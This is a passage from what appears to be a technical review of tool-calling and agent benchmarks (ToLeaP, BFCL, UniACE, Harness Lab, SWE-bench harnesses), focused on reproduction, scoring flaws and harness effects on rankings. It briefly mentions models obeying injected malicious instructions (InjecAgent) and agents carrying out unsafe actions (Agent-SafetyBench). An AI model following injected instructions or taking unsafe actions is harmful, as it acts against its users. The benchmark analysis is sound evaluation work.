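
points lost = share of failures caused by the benchmark × (100 − score)

If 10% of each model's failures are due to errors in the benchmark, a model that scores 80% loses 2 points to those errors and one that scores 30% loses 7. Correcting the benchmark would then raise the weaker model's score more and narrow the gap from 50 points to 45.

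ToLeaP's 10% figure is less informative than the 18.5% rate of wrong verdicts in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. That audit covered both passed and failed attempts, while ToLeaP's review covered only failures and so could not find attempts that were wrongly marked as passes. The ToLeaP paper also does not break the 10% down by benchmark. The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly.

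### What two matching models prove

Chen and colleagues used a fixed procedure to decide whether they had reproduced a benchmark. Each team member had to study the original paper and answer the others' questions about it. The team followed the benchmark's own instructions and changed its code only if every member approved.

The team entered the published scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each metric, then added its own results. It coloured a result blue if the error was below 5%, yellow if it was between 5% and 10%, and red if it was above 10%. A benchmark passed if at least two models had only blue results. If it did not pass, the team looked for the cause and either modified the benchmark or abandoned it.

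It is unclear whether 5% means percentage points or a share of the published score, and the two readings can differ widely when scores are low. Llama-3.1-8B filled in the parameters correctly on 17.14% of RoTBench's clean tasks. The steps between the published percentages imply 105 tasks, so the model succeeded on 18. If the original paper had reported 19 successes, the difference would be less than one percentage point but 5.3% of the published score, so the result would be blue under one reading and yellow under the other.

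The test is strict in that a model counts only if every metric matches. Full matches on two models are good evidence that the team had the right data and a working checker. They are much weaker evidence about the other models, because each needs its own template and a parser that can read its calls. A fault in a template or parser may affect only one family of models.

Two matches can also occur when most of the reproduction has failed. Suppose a benchmark's paper lists ten models and each has only a 20% chance of matching, independently of the others. The probability of at least two matches is:

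1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 62%

The benchmark would then pass more often than not, although on average eight of the ten models would not match. The real chance of a match is unknown, and models that share software are not independent, but the example shows how little the test requires of the remaining models. A stricter test would require a minimum share of the published models to match and would report all deviations.

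Many of the 41 models had no original scores to compare with ToLeaP's. T-Eval's paper dates from January 2024, so it can't contain scores for the smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. ToLeaP's scores for such models are new measurements, and matching the original scores of two older models doesn't show that the new ones are correct.

### Eighteen models without a readable call

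BFCL's results show how much can go wrong after a benchmark passes this test. In *ToLeaP*, 18 of the 36 models with BFCL scores have 0% in every group that requires a call and 100% in both irrelevance groups, where the correct response is to make no call. A model would get these scores if the software never found a call in its replies.

Some of these 18 models may really be unable to call tools, since they include old ones such as Llama-2-7B. But six of the 18 score above 75% on SealTools' measure of correct parameters, where GPT-4o gets 85.9%. The table compares two of the six with three other models. The SealTools column gives the parameter score on the in-domain test, and the TaskBench column gives the score for parameter names and values on everyday services.

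| Model | BFCL Non-Live calls | BFCL Non-Live irrelevance | SealTools | TaskBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 83.3% | 44.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.5% | 50.5% |
| Watt-tool-70B | 84.9% | 84.2% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Phi-4 | 65.8% | 81.3% | 76.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.2% | 57.9% | 86.0% | 55.7% |

Gemma-2-27B can evidently choose a tool and fill in its parameters, so its BFCL result is much more likely to reflect a mismatch between its output and what BFCL's software expects than a complete inability to do these things. Watt-tool-70B, by contrast, is among the best models on BFCL but gets nothing right on this SealTools test, probably because it writes its calls in another format. Phi-4 scores zero on every TaskBench metric, which suggests that its replies failed to parse.

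Smaller differences in format also have large effects. Mistral-7B version 0.2 produced valid output on 91.9% of SealTools' development tasks, but version 0.3 did so on only 11.0%. On T-Eval's retrieval tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.7% when it could answer in ordinary text and 28.2% when it had to use JSON.

Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models such as QwQ-32B struggle to write precise tool calls. The models' BFCL scores are poor evidence for that. Saving the raw replies and searching them for calls would show whether the models or the software failed.

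The paper's BFCL totals also can't all come from the same formula. Ministral-8B got almost no calls right but passed 99.66% of the irrelevance items in the Live part, and its overall Live score is 39.14%. The 18 models got no calls right and passed 100% of the same items, yet their overall Live score is 0%. If Ministral-8B's total is correct, the 18 models should also score about 39%.

### An average that mixes good and bad

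The overall score in ToLeaP is an average across 64 metrics, weighted by sample size. If metric j has a score of sⱼ on nⱼ samples, this means:

overall score = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … + n₆₄s₆₄) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₆₄)

Large benchmarks therefore carry more weight in the average, and so do benchmarks that report many metrics for the same tasks. SealTools, for instance, has separate columns for precision, recall and F1, although F1 is calculated from the other two. The detailed results have nearly 100 columns, and the paper does not identify the 64 that it averages.

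An average like this also makes sense only if higher scores are better on every benchmark. InjecAgent's main metric is the attack success rate, the share of valid replies in which the model obeys the malicious instruction, so a perfect model would score 0%. The paper's description of the average does not mention reversing this metric. If the code doesn't reverse it, successful attacks raise a model's average.

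The effect could be large. The table uses Chen and colleagues' main metric for each benchmark except API-Bank, for which they name none. For BFCL, it uses the overall Live score because the detailed results have no total for the whole benchmark. The means give all six benchmarks equal weight, so they are illustrative and are not ToLeaP's own averages.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
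| RoTBench | 14.1% | 22.4% |
| SealTools | 86.7% | 87.1% |
| TaskBench | 47.4% | 54.3% |
| BFCL Live | 62.9% | 73.9% |
| T-Eval | 80.6% | 77.6% |
| InjecAgent, successful attacks | 96.0% | 22.8% |
| Mean without reversal | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| Mean with InjecAgent reversed | 49.3% | 65.4% |

Qwen2.5-32B is better on four of the five ordinary benchmarks and far more resistant to attacks. Without the reversal, Llama-3.3-70B still leads by about 8 points, entirely because attacks on it nearly always succeed. The reversal puts it 16 points behind. The size of the effect on ToLeaP's average would depend on InjecAgent's weight, but the direction would be the same.

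Reversing the metric would not solve everything. InjecAgent has a second version of the attack success rate that counts all replies, including unreadable ones:

rate among all replies = share of valid replies × rate among valid replies

Only 8.7% of Llama-2-13B-chat's replies were valid, and 75.6% of those obeyed the attacker. The attack success rate across all replies is therefore 6.5%, which makes the model look safe when it mostly fails to produce usable output. Invalid replies can also make precision misleading. Watt-tool-70B has a tool precision of 100% on SealTools' out-of-domain test, although only 0.31% of its replies had a valid format.

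Fifteen of the 41 models have no T-Eval scores, 17 have none for API-Bank and five have none for BFCL. The paper does not explain how the average handles these missing results. If a model averages 60% on its completed tests and the missing ones carry a fifth of the weight, its overall score is 60% if the average skips them and 48% if it counts them as zero.

Individual entries contain errors too. Qwen2.5-7B is listed with an attack success rate of 90.8%, but the two kinds of attack that make up this total succeeded 61.0% and 60.4% of the time. The correct figure is almost certainly 60.8%, which also matches the model's rate among all replies. Anyone using ToLeaP's results should ignore the overall average and use the separate benchmark scores, after checking them for inconsistencies.

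### Whether any ranking changed

ToLeaP doesn't show whether reproduction changes the order of models, because it prints only its own scores and not the published scores for the same models. It reports that its results are consistent with the original papers, but its 5% tolerance is wide enough to hide a change in order. For example, if two models have published scores of 60% and 57% and reproduced scores of 58% and 59%, both count as matches even though the models have changed places.

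The project has grown since the 2025 paper. Chen's project page, *ToLeaP* (2026), lists more than 50 reproduced benchmarks and 43 models. A revised version of the paper submitted to ACL 2026, *ToLeaP* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026), also reports more than 50 benchmarks. The project page still lists 64 metrics, the same number as for the original seven benchmarks, so the number of benchmarks that run with one click may have grown much less than the total. A framework with a similar name, *AgentToLeaP*, runs a different set of benchmarks for longer tasks, including GAIA and BrowseComp.

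The model scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the strongest commercial models in the study, and newer generations have since replaced them. BFCL has also moved from version 3, which ToLeaP used, to version 4, which has different tasks and weights. The team's table of published scores beside its own would still be useful, because it would let other researchers calculate how many models' scores matched and how many pairs of models changed places in the ranking.

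## Ways to run many benchmarks through one pipeline

ToLeaP converted seven benchmarks to a common format but could not fit most of the others into its platform. Projects that run many benchmarks differ mainly in how much of each one they rewrite. Some are launchers, which start each benchmark's original code from one place and collect the results. Others rewrite every task for a shared harness, so that a model always gets the same kind of prompt, tool format and stopping rule. Launchers are better for checking published scores, while a shared harness is better for comparing results across benchmarks if the rewriting doesn't change the tasks.

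### Harness Lab and the original code

Vaghasiya and colleagues built a launcher, Harness Lab, for their audit of 496 verdicts. It covers seven benchmark families, including BFCL, τ²-Bench, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench, in 21 variants. Each family keeps its own runner and evaluator. Harness Lab pins the code version, any local patches, the datasets and the settings, then stores the raw output and logs along with the official score.

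The stored records make it easier to see why a score changed. For BFCL, Harness Lab identifies the first turn that failed and the part of the state that didn't match. It can also line up two runs task by task, which gives evaluators the results they need for a paired comparison, and show the first turn where the runs diverge.

Harness Lab can rerun failed tasks, merge the new results with the old and run the official checker again. This is reasonable after a server error, but retrying ordinary failures inflates the score, because tasks that failed by chance get another try while tasks that passed by chance still count as passes. Suppose a model always passes 57 of 95 tasks, always fails 19 and has an even chance of passing each of the other 19. Its expected score is 70%, but this rises to 75% if the evaluator retries every failure once. Evaluators should therefore report how many tasks they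 retried and why.

Vaghasiya and colleagues plan to release Harness Lab under the MIT License, but their paper contains no link to the code.

### UniACE and the shared harness

Zhu and colleagues rewrote seven benchmarks for UniACE, including BFCL, τ-bench and τ²-Bench. UniACE stores each benchmark as sets of instructions, tools and environments. Each instruction contains the task and grading information that the agent never sees. Each tool is a Python function from which the software generates a schema. Each environment contains the files, databases or services that the tools act on, and every task gets a private copy so that its changes can't affect other tasks.

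The harness uses smolagents, an open-source library for building agents. Its system prompt is about 120 lines long and includes worked examples of tool use. When a call fails, the agent receives the error and a suggestion to try a different approach if it has already retried several times. It must call a special tool, `final_answer`, to finish.

Zhu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on a BFCL web-search question in both BFCL's own harness and UniACE, with the same search tools and the live web. The model had to find the current headmistress of the school that the coach of the most successful Olympic women's football team attended. In BFCL's harness, it stopped after three of the 20 permitted steps and answered "I do not know", a reply that BFCL's prompt explicitly allows. In UniACE, where a plain-text reply doesn't end the task, it kept searching and found the right name in five steps.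 The prompts, memory and error messages also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

### One τ²-Bench task in both pipelines

The audit's task about two cancelled flight reservations shows how the pipelines differ. τ²-Bench failed the agent's correct total of $708 for the remaining flights because its evaluator searched the reply for "1628". Harness Lab runs τ²-Bench's own program, including its simulated customer, airline tools and evaluator. It keeps the evaluator's verdict unchanged, shows that only the check of the reply failed, and stores the human reviewers' verdict separately.

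UniACE's procedure turns a task like this into new files. It combines the customer's reason for calling, what they know and don't know, and their instructions into one prompt for a user agent. It also stores the reference tool calls and a written description of the correct outcome. A second agent acts as the airline's assistant, with tools that load the database, change it and save it.

After the conversation, UniACE runs the reference calls on a fresh copy of the database and checks whether the result is identical to the agent's database. An LLM judge compares the conversation with the written description. Each check gives a score of 0 or 1, and for tasks that use both:

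task score = score for the reply × score for the final state

The agent would pass the database check in either pipeline, but in UniACE, whether its reply passes would depend on the written description. If the description includes the wrong total of $1,628, the judge would probably reject the correct answer, as τ²-Bench does. If it mentions only the cancellations, the agent would probably pass, and the rewriting would have fixed the task without anyone recording the change.

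Scoring could change more for telecom tasks. τ²-Bench checks only whether certain conditions hold at the end, such as the phone having service. Zhu and colleagues say they generally score tasks that change something by comparing the whole final state with a reference, and they mention no exception for telecom. Under that method, an agent would fail if it restored service but left another setting different from the reference.

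The simulated customer may also differ. Zhu and colleagues do not name the model that plays it. Their configuration template has one active model per run, and the settings for individual agents don't include a model, which suggests that the tested model also plays the customer. If so, each model faces a different customer, and a weak model can lose points for mistakes it makes as the customer.

| | Harness Lab | UniACE |
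|---|---|---|
| Prompt, memory and stopping rule | Different for each benchmark | Shared, apart from task and role instructions |
| Tools | Original code | Python functions, some of them rewritten |
| Simulated customer | τ²-Bench's own | A UniACE agent |
| Checker | The benchmark's own | Partly rewritten, often with an LLM judge |
| Chat template and parser | Depend on the model's server | Depend on the model's server |

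As the last row shows, neither pipeline protects a model from a server whose parser loses tool calls.

### What rewriting can change

Zhu and colleagues write that UniACE preserves each benchmark's success criteria. BFCL relies mainly on syntax-tree matching and state checks, but their appendix includes LLM-judge prompts for nearly every BFCL group. The prompts are also inconsistent. The one for simple calls ignores capitalization in function names, while one for parallel calls requires an exact match.

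Some prompts describe the wrong test. In BFCL's "multiple" group, the model must choose among several functions, but UniACE's prompt asks the judge to check a sequence of several calls. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations*, the documentation for another evaluation service, contains the same error.

The relevance group changes even more. In BFCL, it tests whether a model makes a call when it should. UniACE's judge must also fail any call with an invented argument, and the heading of its instructions mentions a "60% Pass Rate" standard. Including a pass rate in a marking rule is a poor choice because it could lead the judge to fail attempts it would otherwise accept.

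Zhu and colleagues tested their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, on 300 attempts from several benchmarks. It had a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 with the final human labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. This is strong evidence that the judge agrees with people, but it doesn't show that UniACE's verdicts agree with BFCL's own checker. To find out, someone would have to apply both to the same saved attempts.

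Zhu and colleagues also changed the environments, using a language model to write a working function for each of the many BFCL single-turn items that had only a schema. These made up most of the single-turn items. In the original test, the model replies once and the checker reads the call. In UniACE, the model sees a result and can continue, taking between 2.4 and 6.7 steps on average, depending on the model and the group. A model therefore has more chances to correct itself or to make an unnecessary call.

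Saved web pages can also reveal part of a task's solution. One question asks for the richest person from the country that produces the most expensive tea. The saved text for the second half is one 176-character record that names only one person, Zhang Yiming, who is the expected answer. But the record lists him second on a wealth ranking, so a careful model could have reason to doubt the right answer.

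Comparisons between models in UniACE can still be useful, because every model gets the same rewritten tasks. But a difference between a UniACE score and a published one may come from the tools or the checker as well as the harness.

### Where other systems fit

Several other systems fall between these two designs or compare something else.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs models with both benchmark-specific and general-purpose harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it covers nine benchmarks. Because HAL tests the same model in more than one harness, readers can see how much the harness affects the score.

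Harbor runs command-line agents, each in a container isolated from the rest of the computer. General Agent Evaluation and AgentCompass add a layer that connects complete agents to several benchmarks. All three are most useful for comparing agents, meaning a model together with its harness.

EvalScope is closer to a launcher, at least for BFCL. It requires a separate `bfcl` package, which suggests that it reuses the benchmark's code, but it adds its own settings and its own average score. Inspect Evals rebuilds benchmarks from Inspect's components. This gives them a common command and log format, but each evaluation can still have its own prompts, agent and scorer.

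| System | What it does with a benchmark | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Harness Lab | Starts the original code | The benchmark's own |
| EvalScope, for BFCL | Adds settings and an average to a separate package | Probably close to the benchmark's own |
| HAL | Runs it with one or more harnesses | Benchmark-specific or general-purpose |
| Harbor | Runs its tasks in containers | The tested agent's own |
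| General Agent Evaluation, AgentCompass | Connect it to complete agents | The tested agent's own |
| Inspect Evals | Rebuilds it from Inspect's components | Set for each evaluation |
| UniACE | Rewrites tasks, tools and environments | One for all benchmarks |

Zhu and colleagues compare UniACE with four of these systems on nine features. They credit UniACE with all nine, and HAL and General Agent Evaluation with none. The comparison is not very informative, because the features closely follow UniACE's design and a system gets credit only for a complete version of each. For example, HAL gets no credit for a shared harness, although it has a general-purpose one.

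Evaluators can also combine systems. Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) directs users to a package that runs Harbor's tasks, such as Terminal-Bench 2.0, inside Inspect. Tasks can change or disappear at each added layer. The UK AI Security Institute's catalogue for Inspect lists 728 samples for the Harbor version of DevOps-Gym, a test of software operations, but the accompanying description gives 729 tasks. One missing task would hardly affect the score, but users would need the list of task identifiers to identify it.

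### Different tests with the same name

With Inspect, one short command that names `bfcl` and a model produces a score. But according to Inspect Evals, its port of the benchmark supports only `exec_simple`, the group with the dice question.

EvalScope's BFCL-v3 has 17 groups of questions, and `exec_simple` isn't one of them. Two evaluators could therefore report a "BFCL score" for the same model without sharing any group. A model that handles simple calls well and long conversations badly would score much higher in Inspect than in EvalScope, even if both pipelines worked perfectly.

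NVIDIA's service lets users run one group of BFCL tests or all available groups. The executable groups that call outside services, such as currency conversion and film data, need at least four access keys. Users without the keys may have to run a smaller test, which still has BFCL in its name.

The Inspect port also changed in February 2026, when version 1.0.2 replaced an outdated copy of the questions with the official source. Scores from before and after that update may therefore come from different data. The update added a way to handle more groups, but the port's page still listed only one supported group, and the Inspect Evals index still describes the port as "a simplified split". The *inspect-evals* package has since reached version 0.30.0, so anyone using it should check which groups the installed release supports and list them with the score.

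### When the paper and the code disagree

A team that rebuilds a benchmark can follow its documented behaviour (what the paper or manual describes) or its released behaviour (what the available software does when run), and the two may differ.

Even a launcher that aims to keep every original evaluator can end up running someone else's version. For example, the scorer in the LiveMCPBench audit is part of OpenBench, a general evaluation package, and its default judge is weaker than the one the benchmark's paper recommends.

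To repeat a published score, a team needs the code and settings that produced it, including any faults. If it instead wants to measure what the paper defines, it should follow the paper and report the result as a new score. When the paper and code differ in the checker, the team can save one set of attempts and score it both ways, so that any difference in the results comes from the scoring. For LiveMCPBench, this would mean scoring the attempts once with the default judge and its automatically written criteria, and once with the recommended judge and the human-written steps.

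If the difference is in the prompt or tools, the team has to rerun the model under each version, preferably several times. Either way, it should publish a list of its changes so readers can tell a repaired benchmark from an accidentally altered one.

### What a report needs to include

To repeat a score, another team needs the exact version of the benchmark code and data, the full prompt, and the tool format. It also needs to know the hosting company or serving software, the sampling settings, the step limit, which models simulate the user and judge the results, the number of runs, and, if the tools are live, the date of the test.

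Zhang and colleagues propose a standard form, the Harness Card, for part of this information. It has seven sections:

- **Execution:** the computing environment, time limits and maximum number of steps
- **Tool:** the available tools, their schemas and the format of error messages
- **Context:** how much of the conversation the model sees and how the harness shortens it
- **Scheduling:** when the agent retries, hands over work or stops
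- **Observability:** which logs and records the harness keeps
- **Verification:** how the harness parses and checks the model's output
- **Governance:** permissions and points where a person must approve an action

The card is meant for disclosure, so evaluators can use any harness as long as they describe it. It covers details that reports often leave out, such as how a harness shortens a long conversation. But its minimum fields omit several items that can change a tool-calling score considerably. The table compares the card with two reports: Zhang and colleagues' own experiment on software repairs and the UniACE results for τ²-Bench.

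| Item | Harness Card | Zhang and colleagues' experiment | UniACE on τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | No field | Dataset, split and sampling seed | Not given |
| Full prompt | No field | Not printed | Source of template given |
| Tool format | Yes | Verbose or minimal schemas | Native calls to Python functions |
| Host | No field | Developers' own services | Outside services or local vLLM |
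| Sampling settings | No field | Mostly the services' defaults | Temperature 0 |
| Step limit | Yes | 50 | 20 per agent |
| Simulated user | No field | Not needed | Model not named |
| LLM judge | No field | Not needed | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Number of runs | No field | Two | Not given |

UniACE's airline scores on τ-bench and τ²-Bench appear to come from single runs. All 11 are multiples of 2%, as expected from single runs of 50 tasks. If they were averages of two runs, about half should be odd percentages. Small differences between these scores may therefore be due to chance.

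Zhang and colleagues report how many runs they did and which services they used, although their card doesn't ask for either. However, "default settings" is an incomplete description, because a company can change its defaults. The actual temperature and top-p values would still be useful afterward.

Another problem is that the card leaves out detail. The compact example for Zhang and colleagues' most elaborate harness has one line per section. The verification line, for instance, lists "anomaly detection" without saying what counts as an anomaly. A much longer table adds that the harness looks for repeated actions and contradictions, and checks every five steps whether the conversation has drifted from the task. Zhang and colleagues write that this table has the detail needed to reproduce their results, so the compact card is better suited to spotting differences than to rebuilding a harness.

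Even a detailed report can leave it unclear which time limit applies. In the same experiment, a request to the model may take up to 180 seconds, but a step may take only 120. If a step includes the model's reply, the 120-second limit applies, and a slow server could make a model fail. Publishing the code and configuration files would settle this more reliably than any form.

A complete card would show readers that two harnesses differ, but not how many points the difference adds to or takes from a model's score. To measure that, someone has to run the same models in both harnesses.

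## Does a shared harness change the rankings?

A harness can raise or lower every model's score without changing their order. The order changes only if the harness favours one model over another by more than the gap between their scores. Some researchers report frequent reversals, but two recent studies that repeated their runs found that most rankings hold.

### Six reversals in UniACE

Zhu and colleagues compared scores from UniACE, their shared harness, with those from each benchmark's own harness. They used two models per test, which gave 23 pairs and 46 scores. In UniACE, 24 of the scores were higher and 22 were lower, and the median change was about 16 points. The largest change was on the online shopping tasks of AgentBench, an older collection of agent tests, where Llama-2-70B rose from 5.6% to 54.9%.

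Six of the 23 pairs changed order:

| Test | Lead in the original harness | Lead in UniACE |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | GPT-4o by 41.2 points | GPT-3.5-Turbo by 27.0 points |
| BFCL memory | Gemini-2.5-Flash by 23.7 | Qwen3-30B-A3B by 1.1 |
| BFCL irrelevance | Gemini-2.5-Flash by 13.8 | Qwen3-30B-A3B by 2.1 |
| BFCL relevance | Qwen3-30B-A3B by 6.3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash by 43.8 |
| BFCL Non-Live | Qwen3-30B-A3B by 0.8 | Gemini-2.5-Flash by 9.6 |
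| MultiAgentBench coding | GPT-4o-mini by 3.0 | Llama-3.1-70B by 5.8 |

The table includes four of BFCL's seven groups, but none is strong evidence of a reversal. In three of them, either the original lead or the UniACE lead is only about one or two points. The fourth, relevance, has only 16 items. Qwen originally led Gemini 13 to 12 on these, while in UniACE Gemini led 13 to 6. UniACE's stricter rule for judging this group may explain Qwen's drop better than the harness does.

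The τ-bench retail tasks are the only ones where the ranking reversed and the lead was large both times. GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 28.7% in UniACE, while GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. The UniACE scores correspond to 33 and 64 of the 115 tasks, a gap that chance would almost never produce between two equally good models.

The other 17 pairs kept their order, but the gaps between them often changed a lot. GPT-3.5-Turbo's lead over Llama-2-70B on the shopping tasks shrank from 58.5 points to 1.6. In all three τ²-Bench domains, DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed ahead of GPT-4.1-mini, although it lost between 11 and 36 points. The changes on MultiAgentBench are hard to interpret because the original benchmark calculates its scores differently.

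A harness that handles tool calls better can lower a score. On Agent-SafetyBench, which measures how often an agent behaves safely, Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 31.2% to 21.0% in UniACE, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 37.3% to 22.9%. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the models carried out more of their actions, including unsafe ones that would have failed in the original harness.

### Whether the shared harness is at fault

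The original τ-bench harness may have favoured GPT-4o, or UniACE may favour GPT-3.5-Turbo. Comparing two harnesses can't show which explanation is right, and Zhu and colleagues did not run a third.

Their explanation, based on reading some of the records, is that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote concise calls that the harness could run directly, while GPT-4o's wordier replies delayed its calls or caused format errors. On average, though, both models wrote about 800 tokens per retail task. GPT-4o took 9.5 steps on average and GPT-3.5-Turbo took 8.5.

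The scores of newer models suggest that the problem is in UniACE's version of the retail tasks. Of the four newer models, only GPT-5-mini (59.1%) beat GPT-3.5-Turbo (55.7%), while DeepSeek-V3.2 (41.7%), Qwen3-235B (31.3%) and Gemini-3-Flash (24.4%) scored lower. GPT-3.5-Turbo is unlikely to be better at customer service than three much newer models. Something in the shared setup probably makes them fail, such as the LLM judge, the comparison of final databases or the simulated customer, which the tested model may itself play. UniACE changed all of these along with the harness, so the scores don't reveal which one is responsible.

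On AgentBench's database tasks, by contrast, the original harness seems to have been the problem. It required models to write their actions as text in a set format, and many replies failed to parse. With the shared harness, which uses structured tool calls, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3% and Llama-2-70B's from 13.0% to 55.5%. But the shared harness lowered Llama-2-70B's score on web browsing from 19.0% to zero. This model had no training in tool calling and had to produce its calls as JSON from instructions in the prompt.

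A shared harness doesn't necessarily suit every model equally. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to label the causes of failed attempts. Parsing failures made up 37.8% of the labels for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 16.9% for Gemini-3-Flash. Running out of steps made up 32.4% for GPT-5-mini and 24.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

It is unclear how the paper applied its limit of 20 steps per agent, because several averages are higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 34.6 steps on τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, which is possible because the paper adds up the steps of all agents in a task, including the simulated customer. That doesn't explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's average of 27.0 steps in AgentBench's card game, where it appears to be the only agent. The limit may have applied to each round of the game, but the paper doesn't mention this.

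Zhu and colleagues also report no repeated runs, so a one-point lead on BFCL's memory tasks could easily be due to chance, though the retail reversal can't be.

### When a harness reverses a ranking

Zhang and colleagues go further than UniACE. They argue that on long tasks, with models of similar strength, the harness often affects the score more than the model does, because it determines the model's input at every step. If the harness cuts an important file from the conversation or fails to report an error, no model can correct for it. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but recovering from them still depends partly on the harness.

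To test the claim, they propose running several models in several harnesses and splitting the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread, into three parts:

total variance = variance of the models' averages + variance of the harnesses' averages + variance of the interaction

The interaction is the part of a score that the averages don't predict. For one model in one harness:

interaction = score − model's average − harness's average + overall average

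In two example cases, models A and B each run in two harnesses. The average scores are the same in both cases, but the effect of switching harnesses depends on the model only in the second. This interaction can change which model ranks higher.

| Case | Model | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | A | 52% | 72% | 62% |
| No interaction | B | 48% | 68% | 58% |
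| Interaction | A | 57% | 67% | 62% |
| Interaction | B | 43% | 73% | 58% |

The harness variance is 100 squared points in both cases, and the model variance is only 4. In the first case, which has no interaction, A leads by 4 points in either harness, even though switching harnesses moves both scores by 20. In the second case, every score is 5 points above or below the value predicted from the averages, so the interaction variance is 25. A leads by 14 points in the first harness and trails by 6 in the second. However large the harness effect is, the ranking reverses only if the interaction is large enough to outweigh the difference between the models.

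Changing the harness can shift two models' scores equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose results Zhang and colleagues cite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-Agent, a harness made for programming, and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower in the general-purpose harness, so Claude's lead stayed at 22 points. The effect was not the same for every model, since o4-mini's scores in the two harnesses differed by nearly 48 points.

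Zhang and colleagues also cite a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a harder test. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that harness. Such comparisons suggest that the harness affects scores, but different teams built the harnesses with different budgets, and the scores don't show which of the many differences mattered.

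### Three models in three harnesses

In a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using harnesses they built themselves. The minimal harness keeps the whole history, passes on raw error messages and does not retry failed tools. The improved one shortens the history, offers fewer tools and retries after some errors. The full one also checks the model's work and can return to an earlier state. Each score is the mean of two runs.

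| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Moving from the minimal to the full harness adds 8.5 to 13 points, while the models differ by at most 5 points within any harness. Zhang and colleagues report that harness variance is 7.8 times model variance, but both figures include the interaction between harness and model. Separating the components using the table gives variances of 16.67 squared points for the harness, 0.56 for the model and 1.81 for the interaction. The harness therefore accounts for about 88% of the total variance and the interaction for about 10%.

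These proportions depend heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. They picked three models for their almost equal scores on a public leaderboard, and they designed the harnesses to differ in quality. Including a weaker model would have increased the model variance, and using three good harnesses would probably have reduced the harness variance. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar strength and say the ratio of 7.8 is not universal.

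The 50-step limit may also have increased the differences. In the records, attempts with the minimal harness often failed because the model ran out of steps, and some of them might have succeeded with a higher limit.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether two models ranked in a different order under two harnesses, and counted six reversals in nine such comparisons. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200. The other three each include a lead of 2 or 2.5 points, which is also too small to establish an order with 100 tasks. The experiment is good evidence that a better harness can raise scores, but not that it changes which model is best.

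The two runs of each combination are also surprisingly close, never differing by more than one point, and the paper doesn't comment on this. In Liu and Han's reruns on a larger part of the same benchmark, 6% to 8% of tasks changed outcome. At that rate, nine pairs of runs would all be this close less than 1% of the time.

### Seven models in three coding harnesses

Liu and Han tested harnesses that programmers already use. Claude Code and OpenCode give the model tools for searching and editing files and shorten the history when it gets too long. The much simpler mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line. Seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of them also attempted a larger set of 445.

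No harness was best overall. On the hard tasks, each harness had the highest score with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. The harnesses' average scores across all seven models were within 1.5 points of each other. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

At the median, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as a rerun and half the share for swapping the model. Liu and Han also compared which files the agents edited, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same files. Reruns scored 0.80, different harnesses 0.79 and different models 0.74.

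They then checked whether each harness could reliably solve some tasks that another could not. With the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which exactly one of two harnesses solved a task in each of two runs. It was the same harness both times in five cases and a different one in seven, about as expected by chance. When they compared the two Qwen models in the same way, the same model solved the task both times in 10 of 15 cases.

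One exception was Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, where OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses. Many replies in OpenCode reached the maximum length, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, does not ask the model to continue, which may explain the gap. With a higher maximum, successes on 73 affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This fits the explanation, but the increase is not statistically significant.

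With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. But on the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with this model. The 14-point lead may apply only to very hard tasks, or chance may have exaggerated it.

On the larger set, the models ranked the same in all three harnesses despite the 8-point effect. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, followed by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On the hard tasks, Opus was always first and Qwen3.6 always last, but models between them changed places. HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the same average over the three harnesses, but HY4 led by 10 points in mini-SWE-agent and trailed by 10 in OpenCode. With only 45 tasks, some of this variation could be chance, but it closely resembles the second case in the example.

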